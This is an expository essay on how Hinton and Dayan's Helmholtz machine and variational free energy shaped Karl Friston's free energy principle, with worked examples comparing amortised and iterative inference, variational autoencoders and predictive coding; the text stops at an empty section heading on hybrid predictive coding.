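# Karl Friston's debt to Geoffrey Hinton: the Helmholtz machine and the free energy principle

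## The Helmholtz machine and the free energy it minimises

The free energy principle is the claim that one can describe self-organising systems, including brains, as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the principle in the 2000s and credits part of it to earlier work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did much of that work in the early 1990s with Peter Dayan, a theoretical neuroscientist. The best-known result of their work is the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Dayan, Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel published in 1995.

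### Why hidden causes are hard to learn

The Helmholtz machine learns to find the structure behind observations, such as small images, without labels. It uses a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce observations. A generative model of street photographs might first choose the weather, the hour and the positions of the cars at random, and then generate the pixels that such a scene would produce.

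It is easy to run a model of this kind forwards, from causes to pixels. Learning also requires working backwards from pixels to causes, because the link between rain and grey pixels can't be improved without some idea of which photographs show rain. In principle, Bayes' rule makes this possible. An explanation is a setting of all the hidden causes at once, and its posterior probability (its probability given the observation) is the joint probability of the explanation and the observation divided by the total probability of the observation. That total is a sum over every possible explanation. Twenty causes that are each present or absent make about a million explanations, and a hundred make about 10³⁰.

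A few models avoid the problem. As Dayan and Hinton explained in *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* in 1996, the sum stays short if only one cause can be active at a time, and it has an exact solution if every unit is linear with Gaussian noise. Neither case is much use for a network with many layers, where several causes combine in nonlinear ways. Hinton's earlier Boltzmann machine handled such networks by random sampling, flipping hidden units one at a time until the network settled into typical states. It was hard to tell when the network had settled, and the learning rule subtracted one noisy average from another, so late in training the noise swamped the difference.

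### A bound in place of the sum

The 1995 machine replaces the sum with a quantity that is easier to handle. Write d for an observation and a for one explanation of it. The energy of the explanation is the negative logarithm of the joint probability under the generative model:

E(a) = −log p(a, d) = −log p(a) − log p(d | a)

Energy is low for an explanation that is plausible in itself and makes the observation likely. Now take any probability distribution Q over explanations, however crude, as a guess at the posterior. Variational free energy, F, is the expected energy under Q minus the entropy of Q, which measures how widely Q spreads its probability:

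F = Σ Q(a) E(a) − H(Q), with H(Q) = −Σ Q(a) log Q(a)

The sum still runs over all the explanations, but the modeller can choose a Q simple enough that the sum splits into small parts or can be estimated well from a few random samples.

What F has to do with the original problem comes out in one substitution. The joint probability p(a, d) is the true posterior P(a | d) times the total probability p(d), so E(a) = −log P(a | d) − log p(d). The last term is the same for every explanation and comes out of the average, which leaves

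F = −log p(d) + Σ Q(a) log [Q(a) / P(a | d)]

The first term is surprise, the negative log probability of the observation under the generative model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from the posterior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The divergence is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise, so F is never less than surprise. With the model held fixed, lowering F by changing Q brings Q closer to the posterior, which turns inference into an optimisation problem. Lowering F by changing the model reduces surprise, the divergence, or both.

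In an example with two possible causes, each cause has a prior probability of 0.5. The first gives the observation a probability of 0.8 and the second a probability of 0.2. The joint probabilities are therefore 0.4 and 0.1, and the observation has a total probability of 0.5. In natural logarithms, its surprise is 0.693, and the energies of the two causes are 0.916 and 2.303.

| Guess Q (first cause, second cause) | Expected energy | Entropy | F | Divergence |
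|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 1, 0 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (true posterior) | 1.194 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |

An even guess gives an F of 0.916, which is 0.223 above surprise. Putting all the probability on the likelier cause gives the same F, because with these numbers the energy falls by as much as the entropy, which drops to zero. F falls to 0.693, the surprise itself, only when the guess matches the true posterior of 0.8 and 0.2.

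### Free energy without heat

In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. It measures how much work one can extract from a system at constant temperature and volume. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, stress that variational free energy is a different quantity. Its "energy" is a negative log probability, in bits or nats rather than joules, and F does not measure how much fuel a brain or a computer burns. The two quantities share a mathematical form and one theorem. A physical system at a fixed temperature minimises its free energy when the probability of each state falls exponentially with the state's energy, which is the Boltzmann distribution. If energy is defined as the negative log probability and the temperature is set to 1, the Boltzmann distribution is the Bayesian posterior.

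Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, is an apt namesake for two reasons. He introduced the thermodynamic concept of free energy, and he argued that perception works by matching sensations against an internal model of the world. Gottwald and Braun note that he never connected the two ideas.

Hinton came to the connection through data compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp were trying to stop networks from overfitting small training sets. They imagined a sender transmitting a network's weights, and then its remaining errors, to a receiver in as few bits as possible. Imprecise weights should take few bits to send, but the sender has to pick a precise value for each, using random bits to make the choice. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, it can rerun the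 learning algorithm, work out the distribution from which the sender picked each weight, and so recover the random bits. Since the random bits have also been communicated, the sender can subtract them from the message length. The net number of bits for a weight is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the sender's distribution for it and the prior distribution that both sides had agreed on. For a more elaborate code, in which the sender also chooses among several priors, Hinton and van Camp borrowed a result from statistical mechanics and wrote out the Helmholtz free energy at a temperature of 1.

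A year later, Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* applied the refund to the description of each input rather than to the weights. Their network, an autoencoder, turns an input into a code with one set of weights and reconstructs the input from the code with another. The energy of a code is the number of bits needed to send it plus the number needed to correct the reconstruction. If two codes have the same energy, the choice between them can carry one bit of another message, so describing the input takes one bit fewer than it would with either code alone. The refund is the entropy term, and the total after subtracting it is F. In one test, the network learned to describe images of simple curves with four groups of six hidden units, each group representing one segment of the curve. It needed about 25 bits to describe a new image, compared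 with 40 for a single group of 24 units, only one of which could be active at a time.

The best distribution over codes is the Boltzmann distribution, which takes exponentially long to compute. In the part of that paper that mattered for later work, Hinton and Zemel pointed out that a network can still learn with a worse distribution. The description length calculated from the worse distribution is too high by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, but the network learns by reducing that length.

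Neal and Hinton had meanwhile arrived at the same conclusion from statistics, in a manuscript they circulated in 1993. They studied expectation maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between an E-step, which computes the posterior over the hidden variables with the parameters fixed, and an M-step, which refits the parameters with that posterior fixed. Neal and Hinton showed that both steps lower F, the first by changing Q and the second by changing the parameters. The E-step therefore need not be complete. One can update Q for a single data point before moving to the M-step, an approach that converged faster than the standard method in their test on a mixture model. One can also restrict Q to a convenient family that does not contain the true posterior. Each round is then guaranteed to lower the bound but not surprise itself, which may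 rise.

### Two sets of weights

A Helmholtz machine is a stack of layers with the observation at the bottom. In the basic version each unit is either on or off, and the probability that it is on is an S-shaped logistic function of its weighted input. Two sets of weights connect neighbouring layers. The generative weights run downwards and make up the generative model, in which the states of one layer set the probabilities for the layer below. The recognition weights run upwards and make up the recognition model, which maps an observation to a probability distribution over its hidden causes. That distribution is the Q of the bound. Standard EM would compute Q afresh for every observation, whereas the Helmholtz machine stores the procedure in its recognition weights and computes Q in one upward pass.

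The pass takes little computation because the recognition model treats the units within a layer as independent, given the states of the layer below. A layer of n units therefore needs n probabilities instead of one for each of its 2ⁿ patterns. Dayan and Hinton give an example of what this assumption leaves out. Two causes are each present with a probability of 0.1, and either is enough to produce the observation. When the observation occurs, the posterior gives 0.47 to the first cause alone, 0.47 to the second alone and 0.05 to both. Each cause explains the other away, and independent units cannot represent this "one or the other" relationship. If each unit comes on with its correct individual probability of about 0.52, both will come on 27 per cent of the time and neither will 23 per cent of the time, although the true probability of neither is almost nil.

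The loss is smaller than it looks because the generative model is learning too. F includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so among generative models that fit the data equally well, minimising F favours one whose hidden variables are closer to independent in the posterior, which makes the posterior easier for the recogniser to approximate.

The first demonstration was the "shifter" problem. Each image had four rows of eight pixels. Some rows carried a random pattern, and the others carried the same pattern shifted one pixel to the left or right. No single pixel gives any evidence of the direction, which can be inferred only by comparing rows. Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel trained a machine with three layers, counting the image itself, without labelling the direction or specifying that there was one to find. Units in the middle layer came to represent a lit pixel together with its shifted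 copy, and the top layer came to represent the direction these local shifts shared.

This machine was a simplified version that passed average firing probabilities up the network instead of random on-off states, which allowed ordinary gradient descent on both sets of weights. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that the averages lose any correlation between one hidden layer and the next. For example, a row of alternately lit pixels looks the same whether it has moved left or right, except at the edges. The correct answer is "left, with all the left-shift units, or right, with all the right-shift units", but the simplified recogniser could only give every unit an intermediate value. They also approximated the expected energy in a way that did not preserve the inequality, so the quantity this first machine minimised was not guaranteed to lie above surprise.

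### Wake and sleep

The second version of the machine kept the random states and used a learning procedure called the wake-sleep algorithm. It has two phases.

In the wake phase the network receives a real observation. The recognition weights drive the units upward, one layer at a time, and each unit turns on with its computed probability. The result is one complete explanation, a sample from Q. The algorithm then treats this explanation as correct. It keeps the recognition weights fixed and adjusts the generative weights so that each layer would have been more likely to produce the states found in the layer below. Each generative weight changes by a small constant times the state of the upper unit times the error in the prediction for the lower unit.

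In the sleep phase, the network receives no input. The top units turn on at random according to their generative biases, and the generative weights drive the layers below to produce a made-up observation, or "fantasy", at the bottom. Because the network generated the fantasy, its true causes are known. The algorithm adjusts the recognition weights, by the same kind of rule, to make them more likely to recover those causes. Each weight change depends only on the two units that the connection joins, which made the procedure attractive as a hypothesis about the cortex, since the cortex has no obvious way to send detailed error signals back through many layers.

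The wake phase follows the slope of F, on average over samples, but the sleep phase does not. To lower F, the recognition weights would have to reduce the divergence of Q from the posterior, averaged under Q and on real observations. Sleep instead reduces the divergence of the posterior from Q, averaged under the posterior and on fantasies. Early in training the fantasies look little like the data, so the recogniser is trained on the wrong inputs. The reversal matters even when the fantasies are good, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric. In the example of the two rival causes, each unit learns its correct individual probability during sleep, and the recogniser then outputs "neither" almost a quarter of the time, which greatly increases F. A recogniser that always named only the first cause would have a lower F, although it would be wrong about half the time.

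So the two phases descend different functions, and progress in one can undo progress in the other. In general, convergence is uncertain because the algorithm does not resemble EM closely enough to guarantee it, though Ikeda (1999) recalled in *Two related subjects of the EM algorithm* that people had believed the resemblance was sufficient. A year earlier, *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, by Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara, had proved convergence for factor analysis, the linear form of the machine, and given a condition under which it holds more widely. Dayan and Hinton tried a method from reinforcement learning that follows the correct slope for the recognition weights. It needs no sleep phase, but all the information from the higher layers reaches a lower weight as a single noisy number, and they expected learning to become very slow as networks grew.

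In practice the mismatch did limited harm on the problems of the time. The Toronto group trained ten wake-sleep networks, one for each digit, on 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits, and assigned each new image to the network that described it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for matching each image to its nearest training example and 5.6 per cent at best for a conventional network trained with labels, even with its settings tuned on the test images.

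## What Friston says he took from Hinton, and what the papers show

Friston describes his debt to Hinton in a short memoir, *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* (2012). The Bayesian brain is the hypothesis that the brain infers the causes of its sensations using a generative model of the world. Friston traces the idea back to the students of Plato, but says that, for him, Hinton put it "center stage in a tangible and formal fashion".

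Friston credits Hinton with two things. The first is the Helmholtz machine and the emphasis on generative models that went with it. He says these became a natural way to think about the brain and a principled way to analyse brain scans, which was his own field. The second, which he calls "more subtle but terribly important", is that Hinton recast the intractable problem of Bayesian inference as optimisation, replacing a sum over all explanations with the bound F.

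In the memoir, Friston also describes the last time he and Hinton spoke before Hinton left London. Hinton invited him to his office and spent an hour explaining products of experts, a kind of model that multiplies the probabilities several simple models give to an observation and then rescales the result. Friston left with his head spinning, wanting to repay Hinton's generosity. Shortly afterwards he sent Hinton some notes on how biological systems might minimise free energy. He never heard back, which he attributes to Hinton's return to Canada, a journey complicated by Hinton's refusal to fly. Friston says the notes came out about four years later as the free energy principle, and he cites *A theory of cortical responses* (2005).

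In a product of experts, the subject of that talk, the hidden variables of different experts are independent once the observation is known, so inference is easy but the rescaling is hard. Somewhat ironically, Hinton was excited about a model that didn't need an approximate posterior at about the time Friston was building a theory of the brain around one.

### Neighbours from 1998

Friston warns that some of his anecdotes "may or may not be true", and the memoir's dates are certainly imprecise. The passage on Hinton opens in 1994, when Friston returned to London for the opening of the Functional Imaging Laboratory at Queen Square. It then describes the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in a neighbouring building, with Hinton as its director, as if the unit were already there.

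University College London created the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in July 1998, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's web page of the same name. That January, *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, 1998) reported that a £10 million gift would bring Hinton and Dayan back to Britain. Hinton was then still in Toronto and Dayan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Hinton directed the unit from July 1998 to September 2001 and returned to the University of Toronto in October 2001.

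The Helmholtz machine was already three years old when the two men became neighbours. Hinton and his colleagues had developed it in Toronto and at the Salk Institute in California. The London years can explain how the ideas reached Friston, and perhaps why he took them so seriously, but not where they came from. The memoir's "about 4 years later" does roughly fit the dates. If the last talk took place shortly before October 2001, a paper from April 2005 followed it by a little over three and a half years.

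### Before and after the notes

Friston was already drawing on Hinton's work in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function* (Friston and Price, 2001), which the journal accepted in October 2000, when Hinton had been in London for two years. The article argues that what a brain area responds to depends on signals from the areas above it. A higher area predicts the input to a lower one, and any mismatch changes the activity of the higher area until the prediction cancels the input. The article cites the papers on the Helmholtz machine and the wake-sleep algorithm as examples of generative models, and quotes the second on their aim, which is to find representations that are "economical to describe" but still allow the input to be reconstructed. But Friston and Price also use Hinton's earlier work with Tim Shallice, on damaged networks as a model of dyslexia, to illustrate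 the connectionist approach that they want generative models to replace.

By 2000, Friston had written in print about the cancelling of prediction errors and had referred to the Helmholtz machine, but the article does not mention free energy, the quantity that the machine minimises. This is what we would expect if he first worked the idea out in the notes of 2001. However, the article is not mathematical and is mainly about how to interpret brain scans, so he may have seen no use for free energy there.

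The theory had also begun to appear in print before 2005, so it is a simplification to say that the notes waited four years for publication. Friston's 2005 paper refers back to two others, from 2002 and 2003, on how the brain might use empirical Bayes, a method that estimates prior probabilities from data. Those papers used generative models as a single framework for a range of learning methods, from supervised learning to empirical Bayes. The 2003 paper also showed that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising the mutual information between sensory input and the neural activity that encodes its causes.

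The 2005 paper also contains only part of the free energy principle. It claims that perception and learning in the cortex both minimise free energy, but it doesn't yet cover action or extend the claim to self-organising systems in general. In *The phantastic organ*, a recent history of these ideas, Friston and Parr (2026) describe the paper as an early formulation that later became the basis of the principle.

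### The same bound with the sign reversed

The 2005 paper writes u for the observation, v for its hidden causes and θ for the parameters of the generative model. For a single observation, the quantity it works with is

L = log p(u; θ) − KL[q(v; u), p(v | u; θ)]

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and q is the approximate posterior. The first term is surprise with its sign changed, and the second subtracts the divergence where the 1995 bound adds it. L is therefore −F. Friston averages L over all observations and maximises it, which comes to the same thing as minimising average free energy. (Confusingly, the paper uses the letter F for the average of L, so its F goes up when the F used here goes down.)

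| | Helmholtz machine | Friston's 2005 theory |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes | Units that are on or off | Continuous quantities |
| Approximate posterior | Q, from the recognition weights | q, an estimate adjusted for each input |
| Objective | Minimise F | Maximise −F |

The mathematics is the same, but the citations are less direct than the memoir suggests. The paper introduces free energy as a feature of expectation maximisation, and cites the statisticians who named that method in 1977 and a textbook by Dayan and Larry Abbott for worked examples. Friston cites the 1995 papers nearby for other purposes. He cites Dayan, Hinton and Neal for the explosion in the number of ways a generative model can produce a given input, and both papers as examples of generative models that draw on Bayesian inference. He also repeats the line about economical representations.

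Of the Toronto work, Friston's 2005 scheme arguably most resembles Neal and Hinton's 1993 manuscript, not the Helmholtz machine. In both the scheme and the manuscript, the two steps of expectation maximisation improve a single objective, whereas the two phases of the Helmholtz machine's wake-sleep algorithm do not share one.

Friston also uses the term "recognition model" for the exact posterior, which q then approximates, whereas Dayan and Hinton use it for the network's own approximation to the posterior. His scheme has no separately trained recognition weights, although he writes that learning should end with a useful recognition model that the brain can apply to its inputs, which sounds very like the Helmholtz machine.

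### From free energy to prediction error

Friston adds two assumptions to turn the bound into a theory of what neurons do. First, he assumes that all the noise is Gaussian. The observation is a function g of the causes plus noise with variance σᵤ², and the causes vary around a prior expectation vₚ with variance σₚ². Second, he assumes that q is a point mass, with all its probability on a single estimate, φ.

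When all the probability sits on φ, the expected energy in F is just the energy of φ, a negative log probability. For a Gaussian, that is a squared distance divided by twice the variance, plus a term for the variance itself. With one cause and one observation, and leaving out constants, this gives

(u − g(φ))² / 2σᵤ² + (φ − vₚ)² / 2σₚ² + ½ log σᵤ² + ½ log σₚ²

The first term is the sensory prediction error, the difference between the sensory input and what the estimate predicts. The second is how far the estimate is from the prior expectation. Dividing by the variances weights each error by its precision, the inverse of variance, so errors on a reliable channel count for more. The last two terms matter when the brain is also learning the variances. Without them, it could make every error look small by assuming that the world is extremely noisy.

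Suppose someone expects an object to be 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and gets a visual estimate of 15 metres, with a variance of 1. If g returns the distance unchanged, the two error terms add up to 12.5 for an estimate of 10 metres and 3.125 for an estimate of 15. The sum is lowest at 14 metres, where it is 2.5. This best estimate is four times as far from the expected distance as from the visual estimate, because the visual estimate is four times as precise.

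The paper doesn't discuss a problem with using a point mass. With on-off causes, a guess that puts all its probability on one explanation has zero entropy, and F still lies above surprise. With continuous causes, a point mass has an entropy of minus infinity, so the equation has to leave the entropy out, and what remains need not be an upper bound on surprise. In the example, the full energy of the best estimate, with its constants restored, is about 0.8 nats above surprise when measuring in metres, but about 6.1 nats below it when measuring in kilometres. The best estimate is the same in either unit, so losing the bound does little harm for perception alone. But "minimising free energy" in this part of the paper means finding the most probable causes, without the entropy term that lowers F for more uncertain guesses.

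The wake-phase rule for the Helmholtz machine's generative weights already used prediction errors. When g is linear, the 2005 paper has almost the same rule for the connections that carry predictions down the cortex. The resemblance suggests that the later rule came from the earlier one but doesn't establish it, since fitting any linear model to reduce squared error produces a rule of this form. The Helmholtz machine uses these errors only to change its weights, not to revise its current explanation of the input during inference.

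### The debt in brain imaging

Friston and Hinton published together on data analysis, which the memoir also remarks on. *Classical and Bayesian inference in neuroimaging* (Friston, Penny, Phillips and colleagues, 2002) recast the standard statistics of brain scans as hierarchical models and used expectation maximisation to estimate how much of the variation arises at each level. Hinton was one of its six authors. The memoir doesn't mention the paper, which is odd, because Friston's 2005 theory also attributes expectation maximisation and empirical Bayes to the brain.

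The 2005 paper makes the parallel explicit in its last section. A listener heard a tone every two seconds for 15 minutes. Four tones in five were at 1,000 Hz and the rest at 2,000 Hz, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the stronger late response to the rare tones. Friston and his colleagues compared four models of the six brain areas involved, each allowing different connections to change between common and rare tones. They scored each model by its negative free energy. If the approximate posterior is good, the divergence is small and this score is close to the log evidence, the log probability of the data under the model. The model that allowed changes in forward, backward and lateral connections led by 27.9, and they counted a lead of three as very strong evidence.

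The result agrees with the theory's prediction that learning alters backward and lateral connections as well as forward ones. It doesn't show that those connections carry predictions and errors, and Friston acknowledged that the models had not yet assigned such roles to the groups of neurons within each area. It is clearer evidence of his debt to Hinton, because the bound that the theory says the brain optimizes is also the one statisticians use to score theories about the brain, and Friston had published with Hinton on the statistical side in 2002.

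### The other sources

Friston's account of his education starts well before he met Hinton. In 1990 the visual neuroscientist Semir Zeki invited him to join a discussion club that Zeki had set up with Horace Barlow, who had proposed that sensory systems encode their input with as little redundancy as possible. Friston recalls coming away convinced that the brain optimised some quantity that should be stated in terms of information or probability, though he did not yet know what it was.

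He then worked in New York under Gerald Edelman, who explained brain development as a kind of natural selection among groups of neurons. Edelman disliked mathematics in biology. When Friston pointed out a formal link between the learning of value and dynamic programming, a standard method for planning sequences of decisions, Edelman sent him to the library for six months to read the great biologists. Friston later came to think that Edelman had been partly right, and that questions about optimality belonged with selection and self-organisation. This probably did more to broaden the later free energy principle than anything in the Toronto papers, which are about learning from data.

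According to the memoir, Hinton's insight was to apply to Bayesian inference the variational methods that Richard Feynman had used to solve similar problems in physics. Friston and Parr trace those methods to a paper Feynman published in 1955. This is a reasonable history of the mathematics, but it leaves out much of how Hinton got there, since his papers of 1993 and 1994 reached free energy by counting the bits in a message. The memoir also cites Richard Gregory, the psychologist who described perceptions as hypotheses, but includes no anecdote about him.

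For the circuit in his 2005 theory, Friston draws on the mathematician David Mumford rather than on any of these people. In the theory, connections running down the cortex carry predictions and connections running up carry errors. Mumford had suggested in 1992 that a higher area sends a lower one a reconstruction of what the lower area should be seeing, and that the lower area sends back whatever the reconstruction missed. He also proposed that deep pyramidal cells send the reconstruction and superficial ones send the remainder.

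Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a working model of such a scheme in 1999. They trained a hierarchical network on natural images and found that some of its error units behaved like a puzzling class of cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. Long lines are common in natural images, so the network had learned to predict them, and only a short line produced an error. In his 2005 paper, Friston called this the most detailed and compelling analysis of such effects. Friston and Price had already cited the model in 2000, in the article that leaves out free energy.

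### How deep the debt goes

The first argument for a deep debt is mathematical. The 2005 paper has the same bound, split into the same two terms, and uses it for the same two tasks, inferring causes and learning a model. It also starts from the same reading of Helmholtz. Gottwald and Braun credit Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel with first linking Helmholtz's view of perception to Helmholtz free energy. Friston's abstract makes the same link, moving from Helmholtz on perception to a brain that minimises free energy.

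Friston has also consistently credited Hinton. His 2010 review, *The free-energy principle*, highlights the Helmholtz machine paper in its reference list for introducing "the central role of generative models and variational approaches" and relating them to the upward and downward pathways of the cortex. Slides for his lecture *The Bayesian brain, free energy and psychopathology* list Hinton with Bayes and Feynman beneath a quotation from Helmholtz. In 2026, Friston and Parr again credited Dayan and Hinton with using free energy to make an intractable inference problem tractable.

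Dayan perhaps deserves more credit than the memoir gives him. He was first author of the Helmholtz machine paper and took over the Gatsby Unit when Hinton left. In the acknowledgements of the 2005 paper, Friston thanks him among the colleagues who helped with the writing and the ideas. Friston doesn't mention Hinton there, which fits the story of the unanswered notes.

The circuit is the main reason to call the debt partial, because most of the biological predictions in the 2005 paper depend on it. The paper uses the presence or absence of prediction error to explain why some cells prefer short lines, why the response to a repeated face is weaker, and why the response to an unexpected tone is stronger. None of these explanations requires free energy, and Rao and Ballard explained the first without it. Free energy, which came from Toronto by way of the Gatsby Unit, added a reason for the errors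 to have the weights they do and a single objective for perception and learning.

Friston and Parr make a similar distinction. They ask whether the Helmholtz machine was predictive coding in disguise, and answer "Probably not". In their view, it emphasized learning a direct mapping from data to beliefs using many cases, whereas predictive coding works out its beliefs afresh for each case.

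## Inference in one pass or worked out for each input

The Helmholtz machine and Friston's 2005 theory both contain a generative model, but they use it at different times. The Helmholtz machine uses it during learning. Once trained, the machine recognises an image with its recognition weights alone, and Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel called the generative model "superfluous" at that stage. Sountsov and Miller kept this arrangement in *Spiking neuron network Helmholtz machine* (2015), where they rebuilt a small version of the machine from simulated spiking neurons.

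Friston's scheme has no separate recognition network, so it also uses the generative model for recognition. For each input, it uses prediction errors to adjust its estimate of the causes, following the gradient of the free energy F downward until F stops falling. *Hierarchical Models in the Brain* (Friston, 2008) extended the scheme to causes that change over time, still by following a gradient.

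In amortised inference, a trained recognition network estimates the causes of any new input in one pass. It is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread across all later uses. Iterative inference adjusts the estimated causes step by step for each input. Predictive coding is a form of iterative inference in which prediction errors drive the adjustments.

### A worked example

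Suppose a cause has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is the cause plus noise of variance 1, and the observed input is 2. The prior and the input are equally precise, so the best estimate is 1, halfway between the prior mean and the input.

Leaving out constants, F for an estimate φ is (2 − φ)²/2 + φ²/2. Moving down its slope with a step size of 0.25 gives the rule

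new φ = φ + 0.25 × [(2 − φ) − φ]

The sensory error, 2 − φ, moves the estimate towards the input, and the second φ in the brackets moves it back towards the prior. Starting from 0, the estimate goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, halving the remaining distance to 1 each time. A recognition network needs only one weight, 0.5, to turn an input of 2 into an estimate of 1 in a single step. The same weight is right for every other input, so amortised inference loses no accuracy in this case.

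If the noise variance rises to 4, perhaps because of fog, the correct weight on the input, 1/(1 + noise variance), falls to 0.2, and the best estimate becomes 0.4. The old weight still gives an estimate of 1, which makes F 0.225 nats higher than it needs to be. Iteration divides the sensory error by the new variance, so its estimate moves toward 0.4.

| Method | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
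|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 | 0.4 |
| Trained weight of 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Iteration with the correct variance | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, towards 1 | 0.125, 0.211, 0.270, towards 0.4 |
| Network trained with the noise level as an input | 1 | 0.4 |

The example slightly favors iteration over the trained weight, because only iteration is given the new variance. Without it, iteration would also end at 1. In Friston's 2005 scheme, the variances depend on the strengths of lateral connections, which the brain learns over many inputs, so sudden fog would cause errors in that scheme too.

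A network can also take the noise level as a second input. If it were trained on a range of noise levels, it could learn the formula for the weight and give 0.4 in one pass. In 1996, Dayan and Hinton had already described a "side-information" machine that fed an extra known quantity to both the recognition and the generative weights.

The remaining difference is that the network needs training on such conditions, while iteration only needs the right number in its update rule. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) describes such a rule, in which the noise level sets how strongly the simulated neurons affect one another and how much input they need to become active. The features they have learned stay the same.

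### The case for a single pass

Inference in one pass is faster. A Helmholtz machine avoids the Boltzmann machine's repeated sampling. Predictive coding starts from scratch for each stimulus, even one it has just processed, which Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022) call "memoryless" in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*. It also takes longer in deeper networks. According to *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026), inference normally has to run for at least as many steps as the network has layers before the results are meaningful.

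Dayan and Hinton also argued against mean-field methods, then the main iterative alternative. These methods treat all the hidden units as independent and adjust their probabilities over a few iterations until they are consistent with one another. As the generative weights change, the iteration can become more likely to get stuck at a poor solution, and the learning rule does nothing to prevent this. Even when the iteration settles correctly, a recognition network may produce a better Q. The network samples one layer at a time, so the probabilities in each layer can depend on the states sampled in the layer below.

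They also acknowledged that mean-field methods need only the generative weights, avoid the errors of a recognition model, and easily handle incomplete inputs.

The Toronto group never regarded the single pass as the only option, and the 1995 paper proposed iterative recognition as an extension. A year later, Dayan and Hinton reported trying a recurrent recognition model, in which activity circulates for a small, fixed number of steps and training adjusts the connections so that the final answer is good. They also used an ordinary recognition pass to choose the starting point for the kind of sampling used in Boltzmann machines, and this worked "surprisingly well". A good starting point shortened the sampling, and further sampling erased the influence of a bad one.

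### The case for iteration

Friston's main argument in 2005 concerns causes that interact. Objects hide one another, and no transformation of the image can recover the hidden part, so the brain needs prior knowledge of what is likely to be there. If objects were transparent, the image of two objects would be the sum of their separate images, and upward connections alone might be enough to separate them. Friston makes a similar point about the word "hammer", which is a noun or a verb depending on the context. He concludes that recognition needs an explicit generative model in the brain when causes can't be recovered from the input alone.

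Occlusion shows that recognition needs prior knowledge, but not that the brain has to run its generative model each time, since a recognition network trained on partly hidden objects could store the same knowledge in its weights. The case for iteration is stronger in situations that training didn't cover. If half an image is missing, an iterative scheme can drop the error terms for the missing pixels and use the rest. If a higher area represents the scene as a kitchen, its predictions change the prior expectations in lower areas. A recognition network would need a suitable input and suitable training for each kind of context.

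It is harder to say which approach handles ambiguity better. In the earlier example of two rival causes, independent recognition units could not represent "one or the other". Dayan and Hinton got around this with a "dangling" unit, which takes part in recognition but has no generative connection to the observation. When the observation occurs, the unit comes on half the time, and its state determines which cause the network picks. They warned that harder problems might need an unreasonable number of these units. Iteration lets rival causes compete directly, but Friston's 2005 version would typically settle on one without indicating that the other was just as likely, because its q is a single point.

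Using one network for every input also tends to give answers with a higher F than optimising the answer separately for each input. This difference is called the amortisation gap. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that a few steps of gradient descent, starting from the network's answer, can narrow the gap with fairly little computation.

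### The variational autoencoder

Amortised inference became the standard approach in machine learning after Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013. Danilo Rezende and colleagues published a similar method in 2014. A VAE has the same two parts as a Helmholtz machine, now called the encoder and the decoder. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every hidden variable, and these define Q.

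The VAE fixed the main flaw in the wake-sleep algorithm, which is that the sleep phase doesn't follow the slope of F. Random sampling had made it hard to work out how the recognition weights affect F. A VAE draws each hidden variable by taking the encoder's mean and adding the standard deviation times a random number from a fixed distribution. The randomness no longer depends on the weights, so backpropagation (the standard method for tracing an error back through a network) can work out how each recognition weight affects F. The encoder and decoder then both minimise F. However, the VAE lacks the local learning rules that had made wake-sleep attractive as a theory of the cortex. Papers on VAEs usually describe training as maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is −F.

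Predictive coding is a variational autoencoder (VAE) without the encoder. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, calls it "a non-amortized version of a VAE". The decoder is a generative model with Gaussian noise. For each input, gradient descent finds the most probable hidden values, and a further step of gradient descent improves the decoder. Unlike Friston's 2005 scheme, the overview's version gives Q a width, calculated from how sharply the energy curves around the best estimate.

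In *Brain-like Variational Inference*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) replaced the encoders of three kinds of VAE with iterative updates and compared the new versions with the originals on small patches of natural images. They scored each model on how well it reconstructed the patch and on how many of its hidden units were at zero, since sparse activity saves energy. All three iterative versions beat their amortised counterparts. The best of them, whose units produce whole numbers of spikes, used 25 times fewer parameters. In one test it accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the images with 77 per cent of its units at zero.

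This is good evidence that iteration finds better codes when it runs for long enough. The iterative models ran for 1,000 steps in testing, although they settled within about 70 to 95.

Joseph Marino's *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) describes a compromise called iterative amortised inference, in which a network learns to improve an estimate rather than produce the answer directly. The trained network receives the current estimate and the slope of F, returns a better estimate, and repeats the process with that estimate.

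### Hybrid predictive coding

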